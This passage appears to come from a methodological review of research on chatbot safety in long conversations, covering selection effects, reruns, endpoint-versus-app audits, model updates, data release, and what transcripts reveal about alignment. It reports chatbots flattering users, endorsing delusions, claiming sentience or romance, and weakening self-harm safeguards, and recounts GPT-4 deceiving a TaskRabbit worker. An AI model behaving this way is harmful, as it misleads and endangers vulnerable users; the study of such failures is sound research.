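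DelusionEval's results are harder to attribute to either length or content alone. GPT-5.4 became less protective as Moore and colleagues restored earlier messages from the same user's thread, even after they allowed for copying of the same behavior. Restoring those messages made the conversation longer, but it also added information about the delusion and the user's attachment to the chatbot. Replacing them with an equally long part of someone else's conversation about cooking or tax would show how much of the decline length alone can produce. None of these studies made that comparison for a safeguard, so although safeguards do sometimes fail in long conversations, it remains unproven that length by itself weakens them.

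## Selection effects in which conversations get studied

Few of the threads in these studies were a random sample of the conversations that people have with chatbots. A selection effect is a distortion that arises for this reason. Suppose that a share π of all threads shows some behavior, and that a thread reaches researchers with probability q_1 if it shows the behavior and q_0 if it does not. The share in their sample is then

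share in sample = π·q_1 / [ π·q_1 + (1 − π)·q_0 ]

If 2% of threads show the behavior and those threads are 50 times as likely as others to reach researchers, about half of the sample will show it. Collecting more threads in the same way narrows the margin of error but does not correct the overestimate.

### Choosing threads because they went wrong

For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues picked excerpts in which the original chatbots had shown the behavior to be tested. Delusion-linked behavior appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had written, and in 50.3% of the replies when GPT-4o answered the same messages again. Rates also fell for sycophancy (from 62.2% to 35.5%), relationship behaviors (67.0% to 36.0%) and facilitating harm (11.7% to 6.7%).

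Part of this drop is regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the second time, because the first result was partly luck. Suppose there are 1,000 excerpts with one reply each, and the model has a 10% chance of endorsing a delusion in 900 of them and an 80% chance in the other 100. On average, 90 + 80 = 170 replies endorse one, or 17%. If a researcher keeps those 170 excerpts and runs the same model on them again, about 9 of the 90 and 64 of the 80 will endorse a delusion, which makes 73 of 170, or 43%. The rate falls from 100% to 43% without any change in the model.

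If p is the chance of the behavior in a given excerpt and π is the average of p, the expected rate in the rerun is

rerun rate = π + Var(p) / π

which here is 0.17 + 0.0441 / 0.17 = 0.43. If all the excerpts had been equally risky, the variance would be zero and the rate would fall all the way back to 17%. The drop should be milder in DelusionEval, because each excerpt has about ten replies and luck partly averages out over them.

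The formula also gives a rough test. Selection can pull the rerun rate down towards the average for all conversations, but not below it. The table compares GPT-4o's rates with the averages that Moore and colleagues had found in the full logs:

| Behavior | Full logs | Original replies in the excerpts | GPT-4o's new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 97.9% | 88.6% |
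| Ascribes grand significance | 37.5% | 81.8% | 45.1% |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 85.4% | 36.7% |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 81.1% | 45.4% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 90.8% | 50.0% |
| Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 75.2% | 21.7% |

Five of the six new rates lie between the other two, as regression to the mean predicts. The sixth is well below the average for the full logs, so something besides selection probably changed. The comparison is approximate because a different judge scored the full logs and their rates are averages across users.

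Moore and colleagues suggest that the original chatbots may have had hidden instructions, memories of other conversations or earlier text that the replay left out, and that some may have been different versions of GPT-4o. If so, the test may understate how often chatbots behave this way in real use.

The original replies also came from a mixture of models. GPT-4o wrote 64% of them, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 wrote 8%, and the source of 26% is unknown. This mixture cannot explain much of the gap. Even if every reply from another or unknown model had shown delusion-linked behavior, GPT-4o's rate would have had to be about 78% for the total to reach 86.2%, assuming these excerpts had a similar mixture.

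### Rerunning the original model, and choosing fresh excerpts

Rerunning GPT-4o helps correct for the selection effect, and without the rerun the test would greatly overstate progress. GPT-5.4's rate of delusion-linked behavior is 70.6 points below that of the original replies but only 34.7 points below that of GPT-4o's rerun, so about half of the apparent improvement disappears when both models are given the same test.

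Rerunning the original model removes the effect of luck, but the comparison is still biased against that model. In the invented example, a second model might also endorse delusions in 17% of all 1,000 excerpts, but in excerpts unrelated to those where the first model does. On the 170 selected excerpts, its rate would be about 17%, against 43% for the first model, even though the two have the same rate overall. Most of DelusionEval's excerpts came from GPT-4o's failures, so this bias could explain some of the gap between GPT-4o and other models. It could also be why GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

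To avoid this, researchers can choose excerpts without looking at how the chatbot replied. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on OpenAI's own traffic. They drew user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply to each, and used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. They compared these predictions with ones based on prompts that OpenAI had kept because earlier models had failed on them. When the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, predictions from the random sample got the direction of the change right in 92% of cases. Predictions from the selected prompts did so in 54%, little better than chance.

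Random sampling also let Williams and colleagues measure the effect of an incomplete replay separately from selection. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations and compared the rates of particular behaviors with those in real use. Nobody had picked the conversations for their outcome, so regression to the mean could not produce a gap, but some gaps were still very large. "Calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web search as a calculator, occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies in real use, compared with a forecast of 1.7. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real one. A similar rerun on random excerpts from the logs would show how much of GPT-4o's drop in DelusionEval is due to missing memory and instructions.

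Selection can also make a model seem to get worse. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) describes a test that scores a chatbot's first reply and then continues 270 conversations for three more exchanges with a simulated user. In 45.9% of cases where the first reply followed the rule being tested, the chatbot broke it within those three exchanges. Much of this would happen even if the risk stayed constant. The rise in the violation rate from 25.6% at the second reply to 31.5% at the fourth is better evidence of drift, because neither figure includes the first reply, which was used to select the cases.

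### Who keeps talking

Users decide when to stop, so the threads that reach exchange 100 are a different group from those that reach exchange 5. Suppose there are 100 threads. In 80 of them the conversation is ordinary, and the chatbot endorses a false belief in 5% of its replies. The other 20 are intense, and it does so in 50% of its replies. Early on, the overall rate is

(80 × 5% + 20 × 50%) / 100 = 14%

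If the ordinary threads all end after a few exchanges and only the intense ones continue, a graph of the rate by position in the thread would rise from 14% to 50%, even though the model's behavior did not change in any thread.

DelusionEval's test of longer histories excluded short threads in the same way. For two of the 16 behaviors, this left Moore and colleagues with no excerpts that had 350 earlier messages.

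There is good evidence of a similar effect over months of chatbot use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, when the average number of messages that users sent per conversation rose by about half. The average rose because later arrivals used the chatbot differently from the first users, not because people learned to have longer conversations. The study followed 11,905 individual users and found that their habits changed very little, and that moderately active users sent fewer messages per conversation as time went on. Heavy users also differed from light ones from the beginning. The gaps between these groups were about ten times as large as the changes within individual users over time.

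These results concern what users do across many conversations, not how a model replies within one, but they show that a trend in the average can badly misrepresent the individuals behind it. The same remedy works for threads, where researchers can compare early and late replies in only those threads that reached exchange 100. In the invented example, the 20 intense threads would have a rate of 50% at both points.

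This comparison can still be misleading if users leave because of what the chatbot says. If people tend to stop when it disagrees with them, conversations that reach a given length will contain unusually few disagreements up to that point. The card-game designer might have closed the app if the chatbot had questioned his first print run. An experiment that fixes the number of exchanges in advance avoids the problem, because neither side can end the conversation early.

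Even with random sampling, the measured rate depends on whether researchers sample threads or replies. If the intense threads make up 20% of all threads and have 50 exchanges each, while the ordinary ones have 5, the intense threads contain 71% of all exchanges. A random sample of threads, with each thread's average counted equally, gives a rate of 14%, while a random sample of replies gives 37%. Both rates are correct, but the first describes the average thread and the second the average reply. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages at random, so their rates describe replies and give long threads more weight.

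### Who comes forward

Log studies often depend on volunteers. Moore and colleagues invited people to a survey about "whether chatbots sometimes act in ways that could unintentionally cause harm". That wording would appeal most to people who already believed a chatbot had harmed them. They advertised the survey on social media and through public announcements, and got more logs through a support group and journalists. Someone who was still delusional might not answer such an invitation, and someone who had talked to a chatbot just as intensely without being harmed might not either.

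Without data on users who never develop a delusion, it is hard to say what makes a conversation dangerous. For example, all 19 users in the study by Moore and colleagues treated the chatbot as a person, but many users without delusions may do the same. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe what happened to these 19 users and should not be used to distinguish delusional logs from others.

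Conversations that become public through lawsuits are also selected. Two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included delusions and suicide. Lawyers choose clients with strong cases and quote the messages that best support the claim. Quotations in a legal complaint can establish that a chatbot wrote something, but they are weak evidence of how often it wrote such things, even to that user. News stories have the same weakness, because editors have little reason to cover long conversations in which a chatbot gave sensible advice.

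Shared links probably bias the sample in a different direction. *ShareChat* (2025) presents a large public collection of such conversations, and its authors expect that people mostly share those they consider appropriate or valuable. For example, a user may share a clever piece of code but not a conversation about suicide. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the collection only as evidence about conversations that people made public. The mix of chatbots is also uneven. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), one release has 129,584 conversations, of which 94,086 are with ChatGPT and 911 with Claude. The collection also covers different periods for different chatbots, so an apparent difference between two chatbots may instead reflect when the conversations took place.

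The conversations in WildChat, another popular collection, come from people who agreed to release them in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Much of WildChat's later data also looks like automated requests.

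A skewed sample can still be informative if someone checks it against a better one. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply. On average, the rates of misbehavior were within a factor of about three of those in ChatGPT's real traffic, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to tell whether a fault has become 50% more common. The errors were about 37 times larger for faults connected with long tasks and tool use. About two-thirds of the conversations have no more than two user messages, so WildChat is poorly suited to studying changes over a long conversation.

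### Complete histories and stated denominators

Paying people for their whole chat history removes one kind of selection, because they don't choose which conversations to share. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who exported everything in their ChatGPT accounts. Any conversations they had deleted would still be missing. The participants already did small paid jobs online and were willing to sell their history, so the researchers do not claim that the sample represents the four countries.

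Entry rules also affect which conversations get studied. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 donors, but accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The rule makes sense for a study of how people's use develops over time, but it excludes everyone who tried ChatGPT a few times and gave up, so rates from this collection describe committed users.

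Readers can judge such effects only if researchers state the denominator of each percentage. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, for example, gives the full size of the ShareChat release but states that this is not the denominator of its analyses, which leave out Claude and keep only English exchanges where a user message directly follows a reply. Log studies could also report how many people saw the invitation, how many sent logs and how many logs the researchers rejected. Moore and colleagues report some of this for their 19 users, including the reasons for exclusion, but nobody knows how many people saw the announcements and did not send logs.

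### What researchers keep

Selection also happens after researchers start collecting data. Those who run simulated users usually try several seed prompts in a pilot and keep the ones that produce the behavior they want to study. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts ten times each, and each has a true failure rate of 30%. On average, the prompt with the most failures will fail in about 58% of its pilot runs, almost twice the true rate. In new runs, the same prompt would fail about 30% of the time. Pilot runs are fine for choosing a prompt, but they should not count towards the reported result.

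Striking transcripts are another problem, because readers remember a chilling exchange better than a table of rates. Moore and colleagues had a program choose the examples that illustrate each behavior in DelusionEval, which prevents authors from picking ones that suit their argument. Almost all of those examples have the judge's top score of 10, however, so they show clear cases rather than typical replies. Researchers could show typical replies by printing a few chosen at random.

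Studies that find no effect may never be published. With 14 threads, a difference between early and late replies may have to reach about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true rise is 10 points, every significant rise will exaggerate it by a factor of roughly 2.8 or more. If journals and newspapers notice only significant results, the published evidence will suggest strong drift even though many unpublished studies found little. For a similar reason, Moore and colleagues ask AI companies to commit to publishing their safety experiments whatever the outcome.

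Preregistration helps readers tell if an unwelcome result has gone missing, because researchers write down their hypotheses and how they will test them before they see the results. Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4. One was that their forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehavior would be more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They reported that the data did not support this hypothesis (p = 0.66), as their method did better for only 11 of the 20 kinds. Among the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better for 8. If they had reported only the second result, their method would have looked much more successful.

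The team's predictions involved some hindsight, because they included a change the team made to the software after GPT-5.4's release. But the team finalized the predictions before looking at the real rates they would be compared with, which matters most. Researchers who study long threads could do the same with little effort by stating in advance which exchanges they will compare, which behaviors they will score and how many threads they will run.

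### When a selected sample is the right one

Random sampling is a very inefficient way to find rare failures. Anthropic found severe potential for reality distortion in about 0.076% of Claude conversations. At that rate, researchers would need to read about 3,900 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If they want to know what such failures look like, or to test whether a new safeguard stops them, it is much better to select conversations that are likely to contain failures.

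OpenAI uses models to search its traffic for conversations in which the user becomes more upset or discouraged, and then to examine whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. The method can find problems that nobody had thought to look for, because it does not start from a list of known faults. However, the share of these conversations in which ChatGPT was at fault would be almost no guide to its conversations in general.

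Selected threads also suit experiments that change one thing and keep the rest the same, as when Li and colleagues replaced a model's replies in failed conversations.

If researchers know how likely each thread was to enter the sample, they can even recover an overall rate from a selected one. They give each thread a weight w equal to 1 divided by that probability:

estimated rate = Σ w·s / Σ w

where s is 1 if the thread shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 threads. Researchers read all of the flagged threads and a random 100 of the other 9,900, and find 60 harmful threads in the first group and 1 in the second. The raw rate is 61 out of 200, or 30.5%. Each unflagged thread stands for 99 others like it (counting itself), so the weighted estimate is (60 + 99) / 10,000, or 1.6%. Most of that estimate rests on a single thread, so the researchers would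 do well to read more of the unflagged ones.

Hicke and Tomlinson used weights of this kind to check the model that labeled their conversations. They gave two people a sample with far more of the rare labels than the real data contain, and the two agreed with the model on only 52% and 39% of it. After weighting the sample to match the real mix of labels, they estimated agreement at 72% and 81%. Researchers can't make this correction for logs that come through support groups, lawsuits or the press, because nobody knows how likely any given user was to come forward.

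## Reproducing a conversation study

Most of the rates in these studies come from a single run of each test, on one date and by one route to the model. Someone who repeats the work could be asking any of three questions:

- Does the same thread come out alike if researchers rerun it straight away?
- Does the same procedure give the same rates months later?
- Does a result from an endpoint hold in the app that people use?

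A model might behave consistently at an endpoint all week and then change the following month, and it might never have behaved that way in the app.

### Rerunning one thread

Two live runs of the same seed prompt can end up on different subjects, because one different reply changes the user's next message and everything after it. In a replay, a different reply affects only its own score.

At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, but identical requests can still get different replies because the scores vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A model's scores come from sums of thousands of numbers, and a server may group those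 numbers differently depending on how many other requests it is handling.

Such tiny differences change which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost tied, but every later token depends on that choice. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, about 74% of 300-token replies would be reproduced word for word, but only about 0.25% of conversations with 20 such replies would be.

Perfect repeats at temperature 0 would also be less useful than they sound. They would show the same reply every time, whereas an app that samples at random may give some users a much worse one. It makes more sense to run a test many times at an ordinary temperature and check whether the rate of a behavior is stable. If a behavior occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n runs all miss it is

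chance of missing it = (1 − p)^n

A behavior that appears in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of five reruns. Researchers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a behavior never appears in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate p comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and is roughly 3/n. After 30 runs without the behavior, the true rate could still be about 10%, and after 300 it could be about 1%. The approximation is too high for very small samples, giving 60% after five runs when the exact limit is 45%.

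Nicholls and colleagues reran only two of their 200 combinations, five times each, at a temperature of 1. Claude Opus 4.5 took the same position all five times on Lee's claim that his reflection was a malevolent entity, but with so few runs, it could still take a different position in up to 45% of replies. Grok 4.1 Fast hedged in one of its five replies to a veiled message about suicide, which gives a 95% interval for its hedging rate of 0.5% to 72%.

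These checks make it unlikely that either original reply was a rare accident, but they covered only the models with the highest and lowest safety scores. Additional replies from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o would have been more informative, because those models' scores changed most as the history grew.

Reruns also answer a narrower question than new conversations do. If researchers run each of K seed prompts n times, the variance of the overall average is

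variance = B/K + W/(K·n)

where B is the variance between seed prompts and W is the variance between runs of the same prompt. If B and W are equal, running 14 prompts five times each instead of once cuts the variance by 40%. Running 70 different prompts once each costs the same and cuts it by 80%. But with only one run of each prompt, a researcher can't tell a dangerous prompt from an unlucky run.

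### The Princeton audit

In an April 2026 audit, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether results from an endpoint hold in the ChatGPT app. They took 14 seed prompts, here meaning the user's opening messages, from Spiral-Bench. Five came from a user with signs of mania or psychosis, five were about conspiracies, and four were on more open-ended subjects, such as whether a chatbot feels anything when it shuts down. Each prompt started one 20-exchange conversation in each of four settings, for a total of 56 conversations.

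In the app, the researchers used new paid accounts and ChatGPT's temporary chats, so that one conversation could not affect the next. For comparison, they chose endpoints that OpenAI provides for testing the behavior of the app's models. Two research assistants, who agreed only moderately on single replies, graded four negative behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and help referral). The table gives the average total strength per reply, with standard errors in parentheses:

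| Model and route | Negative behaviors | Positive behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, endpoint | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, endpoint | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o's negative score was nearly twice as high at the endpoint as in the app, and its positive score was about an eighth as high. Each instance adds at most 3 points, so a score of 12.70 means that replies contained at least four negative instances on average. The gap between GPT-4o's two negative scores is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5's negative scores were too close to tell apart, and its lower positive score in the app could also be due to chance.

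OpenAI's apparent progress therefore depends on whether the models are tested through the endpoints or the app. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, negative behavior fell by a factor of 6.5 at the endpoints but only 3.3 in the app. GPT-5's escalation score in the app averaged 0.28 per reply, with a standard deviation of 0.44 across the 14 conversations, so a few must have been much worse than average. Each seed prompt ran only once per setting, so those conversations could reflect either the prompts or chance.

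Kirgis and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference between app and endpoint, including hidden instructions, safety filters, access to tools and further training. GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated more at the endpoint than in the app from the start, but this gap narrowed as the conversations went on and was gone after about exchange 15. Hidden instructions in the app could produce this pattern if their influence faded, as the assigned personas did in Reani and colleagues' experiment.

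GPT-4o may also not have written every reply in the app. In early October 2025, OpenAI announced that sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations would go to GPT-5 Instant, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*. Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign of such routing at the endpoint.

Routing would fit the differences between topics. In the app, GPT-4o showed more positive than negative behavior in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies, which a filter for distress might not detect. One research assistant wrote that a GPT-4o conversation in the app "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o". Whether routing was active during these conversations is unknown. If it was, the app results describe what users received but not how GPT-4o itself behaves.

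The app tests also differ from ordinary use because they used temporary chats, which kept earlier conversations out of the context. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory makes chatbots more likely to reinforce delusions, but they could not test this.

### The reversal between August and October

The same GPT-5 endpoint gave opposite results two months apart. Kirgis and colleagues ran conversations through the endpoint in early October 2025 and compared them with Paech's Spiral-Bench results from mid-August, on the 14 seed prompts that both tests used. A GPT-5 judge scored both sets. By its scores, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive in August, while positive behavior was ahead by a similar factor in October. Human graders' scores for October showed a smaller gap, with 5.05 for positive behavior and 1.95 for negative, a ratio of 2.6.

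OpenAI serves GPT-5 at more than one endpoint, which may explain why this August result differs from GPT-5's safety score of 87 on Spiral-Bench. The audit used the endpoint that tracks the model in the ChatGPT app, whereas the score of 87 probably belongs to the version for programmers.

The most likely cause of the reversal is a change to the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, meant to improve its responses to people in distress. It compares the new version with the one from August 15 on several tests, where a higher score is better:

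| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Signs of intent to self-harm | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Accuracy on factual questions | 0.46 | 0.44 |

OpenAI built its safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the first two rows probably exaggerate the improvement. Still, the update changed the behaviors that the audit measured, in the right direction and at about the right time. The endpoint also points to the GPT-5 version "currently used in ChatGPT", according to documentation quoted by Kirgis and colleagues. The date OpenAI changed the endpoint and the exact dates of the October conversations are still missing. The audit's timeline of ChatGPT developments in 2025 leaves out the October 3 update.

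The design of the simulated user may have turned a moderate change in the chatbot into a complete reversal in the totals. Kimi K2, playing the user, was instructed to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking but to avoid being the main instigator. If GPT-5 became somewhat more cautious in its first few replies, the simulated user would have had less to build on, and the later exchanges would have been calmer too.

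The main alternative explanation is a change in procedure. Different people ran the two tests, and Kimi K2, its settings or the service that supplied it may have changed in between. A more cautious simulated user or a stricter judge should have affected GPT-4o as well, but its endpoint scores were about the same in August and October. This counts against a change in procedure.

GPT-4o is only a partial control, though, because at the endpoint it almost never pushed back or suggested help. With a milder user, it might have agreed just as readily while GPT-5 calmed the conversation. Chance is a less plausible explanation, since most of the 14 conversations would have had to shift in the same direction.

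Researchers could test whether a change in grading explains the reversal. Paech published Spiral-Bench's evaluations, conversation logs and code, as The Decoder reported when the test came out. People could grade the August and October replies in random order, without knowing the date of each. If the August replies still looked far worse, a change in grading could not be the explanation.

To rule out a change in the simulated user, researchers would ideally run one fixed version of GPT-5 with both the August and October setups. Replaying the August threads to the October version would have been nearly as good, because both versions would have received the same user messages. But this had to be done while OpenAI still served the October version.

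### Updates and retired models

OpenAI retired both models tested in the audit from the ChatGPT app on February 13, 2026, two months before the audit appeared. OpenAI did not change the API at that time, but nobody could any longer repeat the half of the experiment that used the app.

Companies also update models without changing their names. Nicholls and colleagues collected all their replies on December 16, 2025, five days after GPT-5.2 Instant was released. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on January 22, 2026, the company changed the instructions that set this model's default personality, to make it more conversational. On February 10, it changed GPT-5.2 Instant again, this time in both the app and the API. Anyone who repeated the experiment after reading the paper in April would therefore have tested a different version of GPT-5.2 Instant.

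OpenAI announced these changes but described them too vaguely for researchers to predict their effect. In its February note, it promised replies that are "more measured and grounded in tone" but gave no rates for any behavior. Kirgis and colleagues and Nicholls and colleagues both warn that some updates come without notice.

OpenAI has also used the name GPT-4o for several models. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original version from May 2024, and DelusionEval used one from November 2024. The audit used an endpoint whose name ended in "latest" and whose model OpenAI could update at any time. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it after a week. Two studies that disagree about GPT-4o may both be correct, because they may have tested different models.

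A date in a model's name helps readers identify which version a study tested. Moore and colleagues give dated names for every OpenAI model in DelusionEval, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, but undated names for the Claude and Gemini models. An undated name may still refer to a fixed version, but readers cannot tell from the name alone.

Some endpoints are meant to change. OpenAI's *Changelog* for June 24, 2026, records an update to "chat-latest", which always points to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT. Researchers can use such an endpoint to study what users currently get, but it is a poor choice for an experiment that others should be able to repeat.

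Open models avoid much of the problem, because researchers can download the parameters and keep them. Someone with enough computing power can rerun an experiment on the same version of Qwen or Llama years later, even if newer versions have been released. This makes open models well suited to studies of how drift works, though experiments on them can't show how ChatGPT behaved in October 2025.

### Detecting a changed endpoint

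Researchers can also check for themselves whether an endpoint has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025), which Kirgis and colleagues cite, describes a statistical test of whether replies from the endpoint and replies from a reference could have come from the same probability distribution. For a closed model, researchers could save replies to fixed prompts on the day of their experiment and use those as the reference.

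Comparing single replies would be useless, since two replies from an unchanged model also differ. A test needs to ask whether old and new replies differ from each other more than replies within each set do. One way to measure this is

M = average similarity of two old replies + average similarity of two new replies − 2 × (average similarity of an old reply and a new one)

Similarity could be the share of positions at which two replies have the same character. If the endpoint has not changed, M should be close to zero. To test whether M is larger than chance would explain, a program shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among the replies to each prompt and recalculates M, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real M is larger than 950 of the shuffled values, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

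The choice of fixed prompts affects whether a team notices a model update. The October update to GPT-5 barely changed its accuracy on factual questions, so a team that tracked only accuracy would probably have missed it. For a study of long threads, the fixed prompts should include replayed histories of different lengths, because an update might affect only replies after 50 exchanges of growing distress.

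A positive result shows that the text has changed but not whether the model has become more or less safe. An update that shortened every reply would produce a large M. Researchers would then need to score the old and new replies for the behavior they care about. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that behavior from 30% to 50% of replies, they would need about 90 independent replies from each date.

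Testing the endpoint before and after an experiment would also reveal a change that happened partway through. Nicholls and colleagues reduced the risk of such a change by collecting all their data in one day. The app is harder to monitor because someone has to enter the test messages by hand. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies for endpoints that match their apps as closely as possible.

### What a study should publish

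Once a developer has withdrawn a model, nobody can generate new replies from it, so the original replies are the most valuable thing a study can publish. Others can score them again with a better judge or a different rubric. To repeat the experiment with another model, they also need:

- every message in order, with the seed prompts and the simulator's instructions
- the exact name of each model, the company that served it and the date of each reply
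- the hidden instructions, temperature, reasoning setting and limit on length
- the judge's name and instructions, its raw scores and the cut-offs
- the number of runs of each test, including any that the researchers left out

Nicholls and colleagues published nearly all of this, including the coders' scores and the program that requested the replies. They could publish it because Lee is invented. Real threads contain names, workplaces, family conflicts and medical histories, and someone who knows the user may recognize the story even after researchers remove the names.

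For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues used software to replace identifying details, and eight team members then read the candidate excerpts to catch what the software had missed. The team could do this for excerpts of up to 20 messages but not for histories of several hundred, so it did not release the longer versions. Other researchers can therefore repeat the comparison between models, but not the experiment that matters most for long conversations, in which GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often when given 350 more messages.

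The paper is inconsistent about whether the shorter excerpts were released. One passage states that the team releases its code but not its data, while others direct readers to a data set on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The data set exists, but access requires accepting Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026). It has 725 excerpts labeled with 18 behaviors, whereas the paper reports 677 tests of 16 behaviors. The two extra labels cover replies that validate feelings about self-harm or violence. Researchers who want to reproduce the published rates should first check that they have the same excerpts.

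The agreement permits only non-commercial scientific research. Researchers may not try to identify anyone, combine the excerpts with other data in a way that could reveal who wrote them, or share them with a third party. These rules are reasonable for messages that people wrote during a crisis, but they complicate some replications. A company testing its own model before release might not qualify. Testing another company's model means sending the excerpts to that company's servers, and Stanford University does not say in the agreement whether this counts as sharing them.

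Outsiders could check some of the results without seeing anyone's words. For the longer histories, a table could list the score of each reply, the number of added messages, the share of earlier replies with the same behavior and a random code for each participant. Outsiders could then rerun the regression and see how much the result depends on a few people, though they could not check whether the judge had scored the replies correctly. To test that, Moore and colleagues could run other researchers' judges on the private threads and return only the scores.

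## What a conversation experiment shows about a model's alignment

In the behavioral sense, a model is aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend. In a stricter sense, it is aligned if it has no goals of its own that conflict with theirs. A transcript is much better evidence about behavior than about goals, so a disturbing reply late in a conversation may not show that the model is misaligned in both senses.

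### Five claims of increasing strength

Researchers and journalists use threads to support very different claims:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The model wrote such a reply once | The full context, and proof of which model wrote the reply |
| It writes such replies at a given rate in this test | Repeated runs, a fixed procedure and scores checked against people's judgments |
| Users receive such replies at that rate | A sample of real conversations, or a test that closely matches the app |
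| The model has a stable disposition to write them | The same behavior across topics, wordings and histories, with controls that rule out simpler explanations |
| The replies harm people | A comparison with similar people who did not receive them |

Even the first claim can mislead if part of the context is missing. In a much-quoted story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit by posing as a blind person who needed help with an online puzzle meant to block bots. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

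A rate measured in a test can differ greatly from the rate users experience. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API endpoint.

The fourth and fifth claims can each be true without the other. A chatbot could harm people with replies that follow no consistent pattern, and it could have a bad habit that no user ever acts on. Alignment mainly concerns the fourth claim, while most public worry concerns the fifth.

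### From a late reply to a misaligned model

In the replay by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o claimed to be an emergent mind after it had read the whole of Lee's thread. An argument from that reply to misalignment needs five premises:

1. GPT-4o wrote the reply.
2. It was a bad reply to give this user.
3. It reflects how GPT-4o tends to respond in that situation, not an unlucky draw.
4. The tendency comes from the model's own goals, not from a role that the thread gave it.
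5. A model with such a tendency is misaligned.

The first two premises are secure. The researchers published the reply, and Lee was dissociating and had come to depend on the chatbot. The third is likely but less certain. GPT-4o wrote only one reply to each test message, but its average risk score over 12 messages rose steeply with more history. The raters did not know which model had written each reply, but they knew how much history it had read, so their expectations could have exaggerated the effect.

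Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. The strict sense of alignment requires it, but the behavioral sense does not.

### The role-play reading

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot plays a character. Its hidden instructions describe a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such an assistant would. That description is short, and the conversation gradually extends or overwrites it, so a user can draw the chatbot into a different character without meaning to. Because the training data include many novels and screenplays, a conversation that resembles a love story may bring out a rejected lover, and one that resembles science fiction may bring out a rebellious machine.

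On their account, the model never commits to one character. Many characters are compatible with the text so far, and each new message makes some of them more likely. Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of this for a character k:

P(k | thread and new message) ∝ P(k | thread) × P(new message | k and thread)

Suppose that a thread begins with a 99% chance that the character is the assistant and a 1% chance that it is a mystical companion, and that every message fits the companion twice as well as the assistant. After seven messages, the odds on the companion are 2⁷ to 99, a chance of about 56%. Each message doubled the odds, and the model's parameters did not change. The calculation is only an illustration, because Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents characters internally.

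If they are right, GPT-4o's claim to be an emergent mind shows which character the thread had made likely. They think there is no true self behind the assistant for the claim to reveal, and that "it is role-play all the way down".

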